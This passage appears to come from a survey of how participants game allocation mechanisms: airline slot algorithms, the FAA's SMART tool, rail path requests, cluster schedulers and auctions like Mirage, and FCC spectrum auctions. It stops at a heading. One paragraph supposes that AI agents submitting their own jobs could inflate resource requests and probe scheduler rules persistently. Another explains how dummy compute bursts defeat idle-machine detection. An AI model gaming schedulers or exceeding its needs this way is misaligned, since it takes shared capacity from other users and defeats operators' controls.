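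Airlines can also legitimately get a similar result. According to *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017), the FAA lets airlines "freeze" flights they don't want moved up. An airline that freezes a flight it intends to cancel in effect takes that flight's slot out of the pool.

Schummer and Abizada then show that a better algorithm cannot remove all of these incentives if it must use every mutually beneficial trade and leave no airline worse off than it started. In their model, each flight has a cost per unit of delay, so an airline can prefer a schedule that delays one flight to help another. Under any such algorithm, an airline can gain from three kinds of manipulation: delaying a flight on purpose, misstating its delay costs, and hiding an empty slot. This is because the algorithm sometimes has to take a good slot from one airline and compensate it with slots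 elsewhere. The size of the compensation depends on what the airlines report, so each can exaggerate to get more.

The FAA doesn't ask for delay costs, which removes one of the three. But Schummer and Abizada prove that deliberate delay can still pay under any rule that fills every usable gap, leaves no airline worse off and lets airlines rearrange their own flights. Compression has a further weakness when airlines rearrange their flights only after it has run:

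1. Slot 1 is empty and belongs to airline C, which has no flight that can use it. Airline A's cheap flight holds slot 2 and can't land earlier. B's flight holds slot 3, and A's expensive flight holds slot 4. Both could use slot 1.
2. If A is honest, B's flight takes slot 1 and A's expensive flight moves up to slot 3. A then swaps its flights, so the expensive one lands in slot 2 and the cheap one in slot 3.
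3. If A falsely claims that its cheap flight can use slot 1, that flight gets the slot, B's flight moves to slot 2 and A's expensive flight to slot 3. A swaps them again. The expensive flight now lands in slot 1 and the cheap one still lands in slot 3.

A gains a slot at B's expense, and the false claim is hard to detect because the cheap flight never tries to land in slot 1. This manipulation fails if A has to put its flights in its preferred order before Compression runs.

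Schummer and Abizada propose an alternative that gives up some mutually beneficial trades to discourage airlines from delaying reports of cancellations. Each slot has a fixed list that ranks the airlines. The algorithm offers the slot first to its owner, and an airline with several offers keeps the earliest slots its flights can use and rejects the rest. The algorithm then offers each rejected slot to the highest airline on its list that hasn't yet rejected it. When the rejections stop, each airline arranges its flights as it likes. An airline never gains by delaying a cancellation report, and every remaining flight, including its own, lands at the same time or later than it would have after a prompt report. An airline can still gain by misreporting arrival times, but only by making at least one of its own flights later. These results are proved for a model, and nothing in the paper indicates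 that the FAA has tried the rule.

### SMART: an AI planning tool at the FAA

In 2026 the FAA began using a new tool meant to prevent congestion before flights depart. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a June press release, announced a 12-year contract worth $875 million with Air Space Intelligence for two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services will be the main software of the FAA's national command centre. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, or SMART, uses that system's data to predict where too many flights will compete for the same airspace or airport.

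The FAA's SMART system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also lists airline schedules and airport capacity. The system proposes routes and departure times and updates them during the day.

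FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's proposals and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there choose whether to follow them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. At least for now, then, people allocate the capacity and SMART's output informs their decisions. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool* reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has called SMART essentially "dumb AI".

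The FAA started SMART on September 21 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports and extended it to all 22 of the country's en route control centres on November 10. By then, the agency said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That averages fewer than four flights a day in one of the country's busiest regions. The FAA has not published a comparison with similar flights that controllers handled without SMART, so it is unclear how many of those reroutes would have happened anyway.

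Most of the criticism has been about safety. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he and more than two dozen other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff (Shepardson 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, but the tool went nationwide after 50 days.

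*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote again on November 24. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate the system and how air traffic control would cope if it failed. They also raised reports that the agency had retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The letter mentioned the nationwide ground stop of November 13, but the FAA attributes that to a telecommunications failure and says SMART does not feed information directly into the control system.

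Airlines might be able to steer SMART with the data they supply. Some of its inputs would be hard to falsify, such as weather and the positions of aircraft in flight, but schedules and flight plans state what an airline intends to do. An airline could file more peak-time flights than it meant to operate, making an hour look congested, and then offer to move the surplus flights while rivals moved real ones. It could also delay reporting a cancellation to keep its place in the forecast. Bedford said in October that the FAA would use SMART to give airlines recommendations on their own schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*, a news item from an aviation research firm. This makes the risk more pressing, because the advice would concern the same timetables that airlines submit.

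The risk is limited because the advice isn't binding and because an airline would need to know how SMART divides changes among carriers, which the FAA's fact sheet and press release don't explain. The history of Grover-Jack suggests checking whether the system moves a flight further back because its airline has reported a delay. That would recreate the double penalty, even if nobody intended it. Neither the lawmakers' reported objections nor the FAA's statements mention any case of an airline steering SMART, but the system has been running for less than three months, so this is weak evidence that none has tried.

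### SlotMachine: swapping slots in private

European airlines can already swap the delayed slots of two flights in simple cases. They rarely trade more widely with competitors because doing so would reveal which flights are expensive to delay. SlotMachine, a research project with EU and industry funding, tried to solve this with cryptography. Lorünser, Schütz and Gringinger, who worked on it, describe the process:

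1. The air traffic manager finds that demand will exceed capacity and assigns delayed slots.
2. Each airline enters a time window for each flight and a value for each possible slot, positive if the move would save it money and negative if it would cost money.
3. A "privacy engine" stores these values and computes with them in a form that no single party can read, including the operator of the platform. It also checks that the inputs follow the format and fairness rules.
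4. An evolutionary algorithm generates many possible flight orders, keeps the better ones and recombines them. The privacy engine helps to score them.
5. The network manager, Eurocontrol, approves the final order. An airline gains credits when one of its flights takes a slot with a negative value, and loses credits when a flight takes one with a positive value.

The project ran tests with real and simulated data. CORDIS's *AI-powered flight allocation cuts costs and delays*, an article from the EU's research information service, says that the simulations found good flight orders while hiding sensitive information. It gives no figures for the savings. A follow-up project was to bring in more airlines. The tests are evidence that the cryptography and the optimisation can work together, but they don't show how airlines would behave when real delays depended on their entries.

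Privacy gives airlines one less reason to stay out of the market, but they can still gain by exaggerating their costs. Suppose moving a flight would cost an airline 10 units and it enters −20. If the algorithm moves the flight anyway, the airline collects 20 credits for a loss of 10. The risk is that the algorithm may now leave the flight where it is, and the airline would miss a trade that was worth making at 12 credits. A check on the format of the entries can cap an airline's total claims, but it can't show whether a particular claim is true. Secrecy makes false claims even harder to detect, since competitors who could recognise an implausible cost never see it. Lorünser and colleagues say the credits will keep the system fair in the long run, but they don't prove that an airline does best by entering its true costs.

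### Train paths

Rail operators ask for most paths months in advance. Each year, under the EU's 2012 railway directive, the company that manages the track publishes its rules and charges and sets a closing date for requests. It then tries to fit all the requests into a draft timetable and negotiates with operators whose requests clash. The new timetable starts in December. Operators can still ask for leftover paths at short notice, which suits freight companies, whose customers often decide late.

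Operators can request more train paths than they end up using without anyone lying. If two freight companies compete for a contract to carry steel, both request a path because each needs one to make a credible offer, but only one of them will run the train. A company that isn't sure of its future traffic also has reason to ask early and cancel later. The track manager can't easily tell these speculative requests from firm ones, and it may turn away or retime another operator's train to make room for them.

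There is much less published evidence on rail than on airports, and most of it concerns paths that operators kept, not requests for paths they never expected to use. The clearest case is from Britain, where Network Rail, which owns most of the country's track, published a review in early 2017 which found that freight companies weren't using about half of the paths reserved for them. The companies gave up around 4,700 paths a week without running fewer trains. Much of the surplus arose because coal traffic had collapsed and freight trains had become longer and fuller. Keeping the paths was hoarding in effect, but it doesn't show that the companies meant to block anyone. They gave the paths up voluntarily, which suggests that many had had no reason to return them sooner.

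Charges can give operators a reason to release paths they won't use. The 2012 EU rail directive lets track managers charge for paths that operators reserve and don't use, and makes the charge compulsory for operators who regularly fail to use them. On congested lines, it also requires managers to take back a path if its use falls below a set threshold for at least a month. The 80% rule for airlines' airport slots works on the same principle, but measures use over a whole season.

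Suppose a freight company has a 20% chance of needing a path that would be worth €1,000 to it. If reserving is free, the company will always ask for the path, because it gains €200 on average. If it has to pay €300 for a path it doesn't use, the 80% chance of paying costs it €240 on average, so it is better off waiting. A company with a 50% chance would still ask. The charge therefore discourages requests for the trains least likely to run, which a ban on speculative requests couldn't do without knowing each company's prospects. If the charge also rises as the departure approaches, companies have a reason to cancel early, while another operator can still use the path.

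When negotiation fails, the allocator's rule for resolving the conflict determines which reports are worth distorting. Sweden's transport administration compares the conflicting timetables by their estimated cost to society, using values that depend on the type of train, so an operator there would gain most by having its train placed in a high-value category. In Germany, the national railway's track company offers freight operators an app called click&ride, which searches for a free path at short notice and replies within minutes. It is one of the few automated path allocation systems in daily use, and it allocates leftover capacity without comparing operators' needs. Because whoever asks first has the advantage, an operator that can cancel cheaply has an incentive to book before it knows whether it has a train to run.

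## Computing clusters: users who tricked the scheduler

A computing cluster is a group of machines that many people share, and a program called the scheduler decides whose job runs, on which machines and when. Users tell the scheduler how many processors and how much memory a job needs and how long it may run, and they usually pay nothing per job. Few cases of users gaming a scheduler have been published, although clusters should be a good place to catch it because operators can log every request and measure every machine. Most of the newer data show that machines stand idle, but not why.

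### What only the user knows

The simplest schedulers run jobs in order of arrival. If a large job reaches the head of the queue before enough processors are free, everything behind it waits, including small jobs that would fit. *Evaluating the Impact of Inaccurate Information in Utility-Based Scheduling* (AuYoung, Vahdat and Snoeren, 2009) describes a common remedy called backfilling, which lets a later job jump ahead as long as it doesn't delay the expected start of the job at the head. To check this, the scheduler relies on users' estimates of how long their jobs will run.

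A short run-time estimate helps a job fit into a gap in the schedule, but the scheduler may stop the job when that time runs out. A long estimate is safer but usually means a longer wait. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a proposal for sharing research computers, therefore treats the reported run time as a kind of insurance that users choose for themselves. In its simplest version, a finished job is worth a fixed amount minus a constant loss for each hour it waited.

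Suppose a job is worth 100, less 2 for each hour of waiting. It has an 80% chance of finishing within four hours and otherwise needs eight. If the user reports four hours, the job starts after three, and its expected value is 80% of 94, or about 75. If the user reports eight hours, the job waits ten hours and is worth 80, so the longer report is better. If the longer report meant a wait of 15 hours, the job would be worth 70, and four hours would be the better report. Neither report is a lie, because the user doesn't know how long the job will take. *FAIR-Compute* models this choice, but its simulations don't test how users make it.

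The scheduler also can't distinguish a job due tomorrow from one that could wait a week. Some schedulers offer several priority levels, but they need a way to stop everyone from choosing the highest.

### Idle loops and mislabelled tasks

Berkeley researchers describe two cases of deliberate gaming in a set of slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*. Their paper *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for sharing several resources at once.

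At a cloud provider, users ran data-processing jobs made up of map tasks, which process pieces of the input, and reduce tasks, which combine the results. The provider set a separate quota of slots for each kind of task. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they wrote their map work to run in the reduce slots.

A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Users added busy loops, which keep a processor working without computing anything useful.

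Ghodsi and colleagues describe each case in a few lines of one slide, without naming the companies or giving dates, the number of users or an estimate of the capacity lost. The cases show that users have tried such tricks, but not how common or harmful the tricks are. They are plausible, though, because both tricks take little skill and neither requires a false statement. Without breaking any stated limit, users found work that the quota didn't count or produced the activity that the company had chosen to measure.

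The slides also include a hypothetical example in which a user does misreport. A cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users run tasks that each need one processor and two gigabytes. Memory runs out at 50 tasks, leaving half the processors idle. If one user claims to need two processors per task, a scheduler designed to keep the whole cluster busy will favour that user, because that user's tasks appear to use all the processors and memory even though the extra processors are idle.

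### Mirage: an auction for shared machines

Much better records exist for Mirage, an auction that allocated time on 148 wireless sensor nodes at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. Researchers used the nodes to test software for sensor networks. The designers knew that the auction wasn't strategyproof and wanted to see how users would exploit it. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) covers the first four months, from December 2004, when the system received 322 bids and 11 research projects won 312,148 node-hours.

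Users submitted bids listing the number of nodes, the number of hours (up to 32), the acceptable start times and the most they would pay in a virtual currency. Every hour, the program ranked the bids by price per node-hour and fitted them one by one into whatever was free in the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid. The system shared the proceeds among all the accounts, so projects that did not bid when demand was high had more to spend later.

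At first, everyone could see the outstanding bids in Mirage's auction, and one user often bid 1 or 2 when nobody else was bidding. A low bid does no harm if nobody else wants the nodes, and in theory the bidder will raise it when a rival appears. But Mirage's users bid once and perhaps changed the bid once, so the auction could close before bids reflected what the nodes were worth to each project.

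The damaging trick exploited the scheduler's 72-hour booking window. Before a conference deadline, users had booked all 72 hours, and one new hour became available each hour. A user who wanted 32 hours in a row had to wait for 32 new hours to open up, but a user who asked for 16 could take the first 16 as soon as they appeared, however little that user had bid. Others responded by asking for eight hours, then four. *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) reports that during the heaviest load nobody could get a block longer than two hours. Bids no longer decided who got time, and long experiments became impossible.

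On 29 March 2005 the operators hid the outstanding bids and extended the window to 104 hours, while still requiring every booking to start within the next 72. The extra 32 hours equal the longest permitted booking, so a 32-hour bid and a 16-hour bid became eligible at the same moment, and the one with the higher price per node-hour won.

According to Ng and colleagues, the longer window ended the short-booking trick, and the new auction greatly reduced underbidding and repeated rebidding. But they had only ten days of data under the new rules and don't compare bids before and after. Within those ten days, a user had already found another trick, which they call the auction sandwich. These are the bids from 2 April for the 97 nodes of the larger type:

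| Bidder | Nodes | Hours | Bid | Bid per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| U1 | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| U1 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| U1 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

(The paper prints U2's price per node-hour as 0.0512, with the decimal point in the wrong place.)

U1 wanted all 97 nodes for four hours and split the request into three bids. The scheduler ranked the 40-node bid first and allocated its nodes. U2 needed all 97 nodes at once, so its request no longer fit. Past results suggested to U1 that everyone else wanted all 97 too. U1's other two bids, both very low, therefore won the remaining 57 nodes unopposed. U1 paid 136 in total, while a single bid for the same nodes and hours would have needed at least 199 to outrank U2.

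Ng and colleagues proposed using an optimisation program to search for the best combination of bids instead of taking them in order of price. They also suggested limiting each user to one outstanding bid, or forbidding overlapping bookings by the same user. Project owners could get around a limit per user by registering additional users and making the project's three bids through three members, which is a form of false-name bidding. By 2008 the scheduler tried ten orderings of the top bids and kept the best resulting schedule. That should make the sandwich harder, since a schedule that starts with U2's bid is worth far more in total, but AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues don't report whether the trick stopped.

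Mirage provides the best field evidence of scheduler gaming in this section, because its operators logged each bid and could match it to the rule it exploited. Its users were a small community of researchers who understood computer systems and competed for the same deadlines. In the days before those deadlines, the price per node-hour rose exponentially and users tried hardest to game the auction.

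Users had less at stake in the same group's other auction, Bellagio. It sold extra processor time on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network whose users already got a free share. It received 23 bids before the operators shut it down in the summer of 2005. Most users didn't think the extra time was worth the trouble of bidding, let alone bidding strategically.

AuYoung, Vahdat and Snoeren later used 15 months of Mirage records and a supercomputer's job log to simulate the effect of inaccurate values. When the errors were about as large as those in users' run-time estimates, scheduling by stated value delivered 20% to 100% more value than arrival order with backfilling. At the highest error levels, it delivered about half as much. The simulated errors were random or came from unequal budgets. Users who misstate values on purpose would choose errors that benefit them, so these results may understate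 the damage from gaming.

### Idle processors: caution or hoarding?

The largest measurement of over-allocation comes from Azure Machine Learning, a Microsoft service on which customers train AI models. *Anticipatory Resource Allocation for ML Training* (Chugh, Kandula and colleagues, 2023) covers about ten million jobs, collected over several months from tens of thousands of users inside and outside Microsoft. Customers reserve a pool of machines and then submit jobs to it. Large parts of the pools were idle, even pools of expensive machines with several graphics processors (GPUs) each.

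Chugh and colleagues suggest that users keep idle pools because they might not get the machines back when they need them. They note that scarcity encourages this "squatting", which makes the machines scarcer still. As evidence, they compare Azure with a private cluster whose users all work for one organisation, and find that Azure's pools were generally less busy. They present this explanation as a conjecture, though, and the two systems may differ in other ways.

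Jobs on Azure also arrive in bursts. In more than half of the pools, there was at least one five-minute period when customers requested more machines for new jobs than the whole pool contained. A customer with such bursts needs a large pool for an hour and little for the rest of the day, so keeping the large pool all day may be prudent. A customer that holds machines it will never need is hoarding. Neither practice involves deception, and the customer pays for the idle time in both cases.

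Ordinary caution also leads users to ask for too much. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling*, which examines a cluster of 2,200 machines at Yahoo, explains that users have to request enough for the most demanding task in a job, or the job may fail. Many rely on default settings because they use convenience software that writes the job for them. AuYoung, Vahdat and Snoeren cite an experiment in which researchers entered users in a raffle to encourage better run-time estimates, but most users still couldn't improve them. If people can't state their needs accurately even when rewarded, a gap between requested and actual use is poor evidence of gaming.

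Measurements from 2026 show the same pattern of idle machines alongside long queues. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that one cluster's GPUs were 29% busy over ten days, while the median job that needed several GPUs waited two days to start. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that a university cluster with 219 GPUs was 19.8% busy over a week, largely because each group had a fixed monthly quota that didn't follow the daily rhythm of its work. Groups used up their quotas in bursts during the day, and the GPUs they had claimed then stood idle until their next active period.

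*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of Alibaba's clusters, which found that users' reservations held some of the idle GPUs. Others were scattered across machines, lacked matching CPUs or were too far apart on the network to work on one job. Much of the idle capacity therefore had causes other than hoarding.

Evidence from inside companies is weaker. Amazon's job advertisement *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland* puts idle capacity at 15% to 30% across the company's GPU allocations and attributes it to giving each team its own supply. It doesn't explain how the figure was measured. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports average utilization of 5% in companies' clusters on the large public clouds, an estimate from Cast AI, which sells software to reduce such waste.

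The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) that VentureBeat surveyed 385 people from organisations with at least 100 employees, and 79% said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. The article attributes much of this to companies that bought GPUs in a panic during the shortage and whose engineers then preferred to pay for outside models, but adds that some companies keep a reserve for busy periods. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who deal with AI start-ups that appear to have rented too much. The surplus suggests that these start-ups had earlier claimed more than they needed, although offering it to others is the opposite of hoarding.

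AI agents add to the demand for shared machines, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* links this growth to the company's pressure on staff over little-used servers. All of this evidence concerns people and companies that hold too much capacity, not agents that request too much. An agent that submits its own jobs could inflate its requests for the same reasons as a person, and it could test a scheduler's rules far more persistently than Mirage's users did.

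### Counters and how users get round them

An operator can measure what jobs consume instead of trusting what users request. Ghodsi and colleagues recommend such measurements as an input to their own rule. Measurement catches a user who claims two processors and uses one, but not a user who runs a busy loop, because a meter records activity whether or not it is useful. Any target based on usage also encourages more usage. 机器之心 reports that Uber ranked its software engineers by their use of AI tools and spent its whole 2026 budget for the tools within a few months. The company had told staff to use them as much as possible, so the episode doesn't show that anyone faked their usage.

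Operators can also take back idle machines, but they have to define idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a proposal for managing university machines, counts a machine as idle if its GPU is less than 5% busy for 30 minutes. A user could defeat this test with a script that runs a short burst of pointless arithmetic every 20 minutes. A higher threshold would force the script to run for longer, but the search company's users cheated even when the threshold was 80%. It would also catch honest users whose programs spend much of their time loading data. As with empty flights, the cheating can use more resources than leaving the machine idle.

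Taking back a machine mid-job can also destroy work, and Chugh and colleagues knew of no public cloud in 2023 that interrupted customers' jobs to reclaim machines. They propose lending idle machines for short jobs, using a program that predicts when the owner will need them. In tests on real workloads, this cut the time jobs took by an average factor of 2.83. The predictions depend partly on how many jobs an owner's pool of machines has received recently, so an owner who didn't want to lend could steadily submit tiny jobs to make the pool look busy.

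Charging teams for what they hold addresses a different cause. An industry source quoted by TechNewsWorld points out that the team that sets a request often isn't the team that pays the bill, so nobody trims the excess. Software that adds machines automatically then treats the inflated requests as real demand. But Azure's customers already pay for idle pools and still keep them. Suppose a team's eight GPUs cost €2 an hour each and sit idle for 16 hours a night, which costs €256. If the team releases them, there is a one-in-five chance that none will be free in the morning, and a lost day would cost €2,000. The expected loss is €400, so the team keeps them. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss would be €200 and the team would release them. So a price that persuades teams to release idle machines in a quiet month may not do so in a shortage.

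Mirage also charged in its own currency and taxed savings, so that idle projects couldn't accumulate large balances. Every four hours, an account lost 5% of whatever it held above its baseline, which shrinks a surplus by about a quarter in a day and almost nine-tenths in a week. A project with no urgent experiment therefore had a reason to spend its surplus on a marginal one, just as an airline has a reason to use a slot it would otherwise lose.

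In July 2024 Amazon's retail business set up Project Greenland, a central system that tracks GPU use by project, shares idle servers and can take GPUs back for more urgent work, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's retail business resolves internal GPU capacity shortage*. Projects are ranked partly by their financial benefit per GPU, and teams must say when they expect the benefits. This gives teams that want GPUs a reason to promise large benefits soon. Amazon could check those promises against later results, but some benefits are hard to trace to any one project. Amazon described a $2.5 billion contribution from its AI investments in 2024 as "indirect". It later said its GPU shortage was over, but it had also expected more chips to arrive, so the improvement can't be credited to the system alone.

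## Spectrum auctions: what the bid records show

Regulators often publish the full record of a spectrum auction, showing who bid on which licence, in which round and for how much. In the American auctions of the 1990s, some bidders used their bids to send messages to rivals. In 2016 and 2017, when the FCC bought licences back from television stations, some owners of several stations appear to have held back a few to raise the price of the rest. All these auctions followed fixed rules and none used a learned allocator, though the FCC's buyback also relied on a program that checked channel assignments.

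### Messages in the last digits

The FCC has auctioned licences since 1994, usually many at once. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. It offered 1,479 licences for mobile phone service, three (blocks D, E and F) in each of 493 local markets. In each round, bidders could raise the price of any licence they were eligible to win. The FCC then published every bid with the bidder's name. The auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid on any licence.

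Bidders in this format gain by dividing the markets between them. Suppose two carriers both value each of two licences at 100. If they compete for both licences, prices climb towards 100 and neither carrier gains much, but if each bids on only one, the auction ends at once and both pay very little. With hundreds of different licences, the carriers need a way to agree on who takes which, but the FCC's rules forbade bidders interested in the same markets to discuss strategy.

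Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to hundreds of thousands, so a bidder could put a market's number in the last three digits at almost no cost. US West and McLeod both wanted Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod had held the top bids in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa, since round 24.

| Round | Bidder | Market | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | US West | Rochester | $875,000 |
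| 59 | US West | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | US West | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | US West | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

McLeod had to raise its earlier bids by $58,000 in Waterloo and $13,000 in Marshalltown to get the licenses back. It did not bid on Rochester again.

Cramton and Schwartz call this code bidding, but retaliation also works without a code. While NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast outbid NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave raised its bid by $256,000 to recover Harrisburg and left Canton to NorthCoast.

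Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search 23,157 bids for such episodes. It looked for a bid in a market the bidder had ignored for ten rounds, against a rival that had just outbid it somewhere else. The program returned 559 candidates. After checking them by hand, they kept 37 episodes, 23 with market numbers in the bids and 14 without. In 19 of the 37, the retaliating bidder won the licence it wanted within five rounds. The checking relied partly on judgement, and the count is probably too low because they discarded ambiguous cases, including some where the rival gave way after a single uncoded bid.

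They estimated the effect on revenue in two ways. The first used markets without signalling to predict what the licences won by signalling would have cost without it. The shortfall was only $12 million to $17.5 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. The second compared the six bidders who signalled regularly with the other 147. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.52 per resident covered, while the others paid $4.34. Part of that gap came from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid $6.16. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same on average.

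Cramton and Schwartz trust the second comparison more. Bidders retaliate where a rival is already pushing up the price, so the markets with visible signals are unusually expensive, and a threat that keeps a rival away does not show up in the bids. The second comparison also has a weakness, because the six companies may have paid less for reasons unrelated to signalling, such as wanting licences that few others wanted.

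### Settlements and new rules

High Plains Wireless complained to the FCC that a competitor, Mercury PCS II, had used coded bids against it. According to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, the agency withheld nine of Mercury's 32 licences while it investigated, then fined the company $50,000 for each improper signal.

In November 1998 the Justice Department sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, alleging that they had used coded bids to reach agreements with rivals not to bid against each other (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*). US West, whose bids ended in 378, was not a defendant. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998) reported that all three companies settled without acknowledging or denying guilt. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's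 *Final Judgment* (1999) against 21st Century states that the parties consented to it without a trial and that it is not an admission.

The settlements therefore left open whether a number in a bid can amount to an agreement. Two bids ending in 378 from the same company in the same dispute are unlikely to be a coincidence. But an agreement needs two sides, and McLeod may have stopped bidding because the price had passed what Rochester was worth to it, in which case the bids would look the same. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the matter, wrote in their study that they "make no claims concerning the actual intent of the bidders."

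The FCC responded with "click-box" bidding, in which bidders choose from a short list of amounts, nine in some auctions, instead of typing their own (Bajari and Yeo 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). This ended code bidding but not retaliation. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii, where T-Mobile had led since round 55. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where it placed no other bid in the auction. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

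The FCC had considered hiding bidders' identities in that auction but decided against it because the bidders' combined eligibility was 3.04 times the spectrum on offer, just above the ratio of 3 that it had set as a sign of enough competition. In 2008 it hid identities until the auction closed. MetroPCS objected that small companies rely on other bidders' identities to reassure their lenders about what the licences are worth.

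Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held between 1995 and 2008 and concluded that the rule changes limited collusion. They acknowledged that the comparison cannot test for collusion directly, because the licences and the industry changed along with the rules.

### Buying back television channels

By the 2010s, mobile networks needed more spectrum, while few American households still watched television through an antenna. The FCC's incentive auction bought licences from television stations and sold the cleared frequencies to wireless carriers. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) describes the auction's four stages. In each, the FCC set a target for how much spectrum to clear, found what the licences would cost, and then asked the carriers for bids. If the carriers' bids didn't cover the cost, it lowered the target and tried again.

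| Spectrum to clear | Stations asked for | Carriers offered |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The stations sold in a reverse auction, where the price falls and sellers drop out. A single clock set every station's price. It started at 900, and station *j* received an offer of

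*price* = *φ* · *P*, where *φ* = 17.253 × √(population served × number of interference constraints)

*P* is the clock price, and *φ* is what the FCC called the station's broadcast volume. The formula offers more to stations with large audiences and to those that are hard to fit onto another channel. The largest volume was one million, so the highest opening price was $900 million. Each round then worked as follows:

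1. The clock price falls, and each station either stays in or leaves for good. A station that leaves keeps its licence and receives no payment, and by law the FCC must find it a channel.
2. After each departure, a program called SATFC checks every station still in the auction. It looks for a way to give that station a channel in the remaining band, alongside all those already staying on the air.
3. If the program finds no way, the FCC "freezes" the station. Its price stops falling, and it will sell at that price.
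4. The auction ends when every station has either left or frozen.

Checking whether a station can still be given a channel is hard because nearby stations can't use the same or neighbouring channels without interference. At the final target, the program had to satisfy more than 2.3 million restrictions on which pairs of stations could use which channels. When the program ran out of time, the FCC treated the station as if no channel could be found for it. A slow solver could therefore freeze a station's price early, at a higher level than if the search had been completed.

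### One station or several

The owner of a single station has no reason to misreport its value. Suppose the station is worth $20 million as a business. If the owner leaves the auction while the price is still $30 million, it gives up a possible profit of up to $10 million. If it stays after the price has fallen to $15 million, the station may freeze at that price, and the owner would lose $5 million. The owner's decision doesn't change the price at which its station freezes, because that depends on other stations leaving. The price it receives is the highest value it could have reported and still sold, which is a seller's version of the critical payment. Milgrom and Segal proved that this kind of auction is strategyproof, but their proof assumes that each bidder has only one thing to sell.

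Doraszelski and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, only one channel is left for three stations, each with a broadcast volume of 1. Firm A owns two of the stations.

| Station | Value on air | If all bid honestly | If A withholds its second station |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 100 | sells for 500 | sells for 900 |
| A's second | 300 | sells for 500 | stays on air |
| B's | 500 | stays on air | sells for 900 |
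| **FCC pays** | | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| **A's profit** | | 600 | 800 |

With honest bids, B leaves when the clock reaches 500 and takes the only channel, so both of A's stations freeze at a price of 500. If A instead withdraws its second station at the start, that station takes the channel and the other two freeze at 900. A loses a profit of 200 on the station it keeps but gains 400 on the one it sells. The FCC pays 80% more for the same number of stations, and the station left on the air is worth 300 instead of 500.

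Withholding isn't always profitable. If B's station were worth 700, honest bidding would give A 700 for each station, and withholding one would earn it 200 more on the other but cost it 400. In general, the tactic suits an owner that can withhold a station with a small broadcast volume and a high value as a business, and sell one with a large volume, because a larger volume means a larger gain from each rise in the clock price.

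The auction also guarantees that no coalition of single-station owners can misreport in a way that makes every member strictly better off. That guarantee doesn't apply to A, which owns both stations. A's second station does worse than under honest bidding, but A accepts the loss because it also collects the gain on the first.

### The estimated cost

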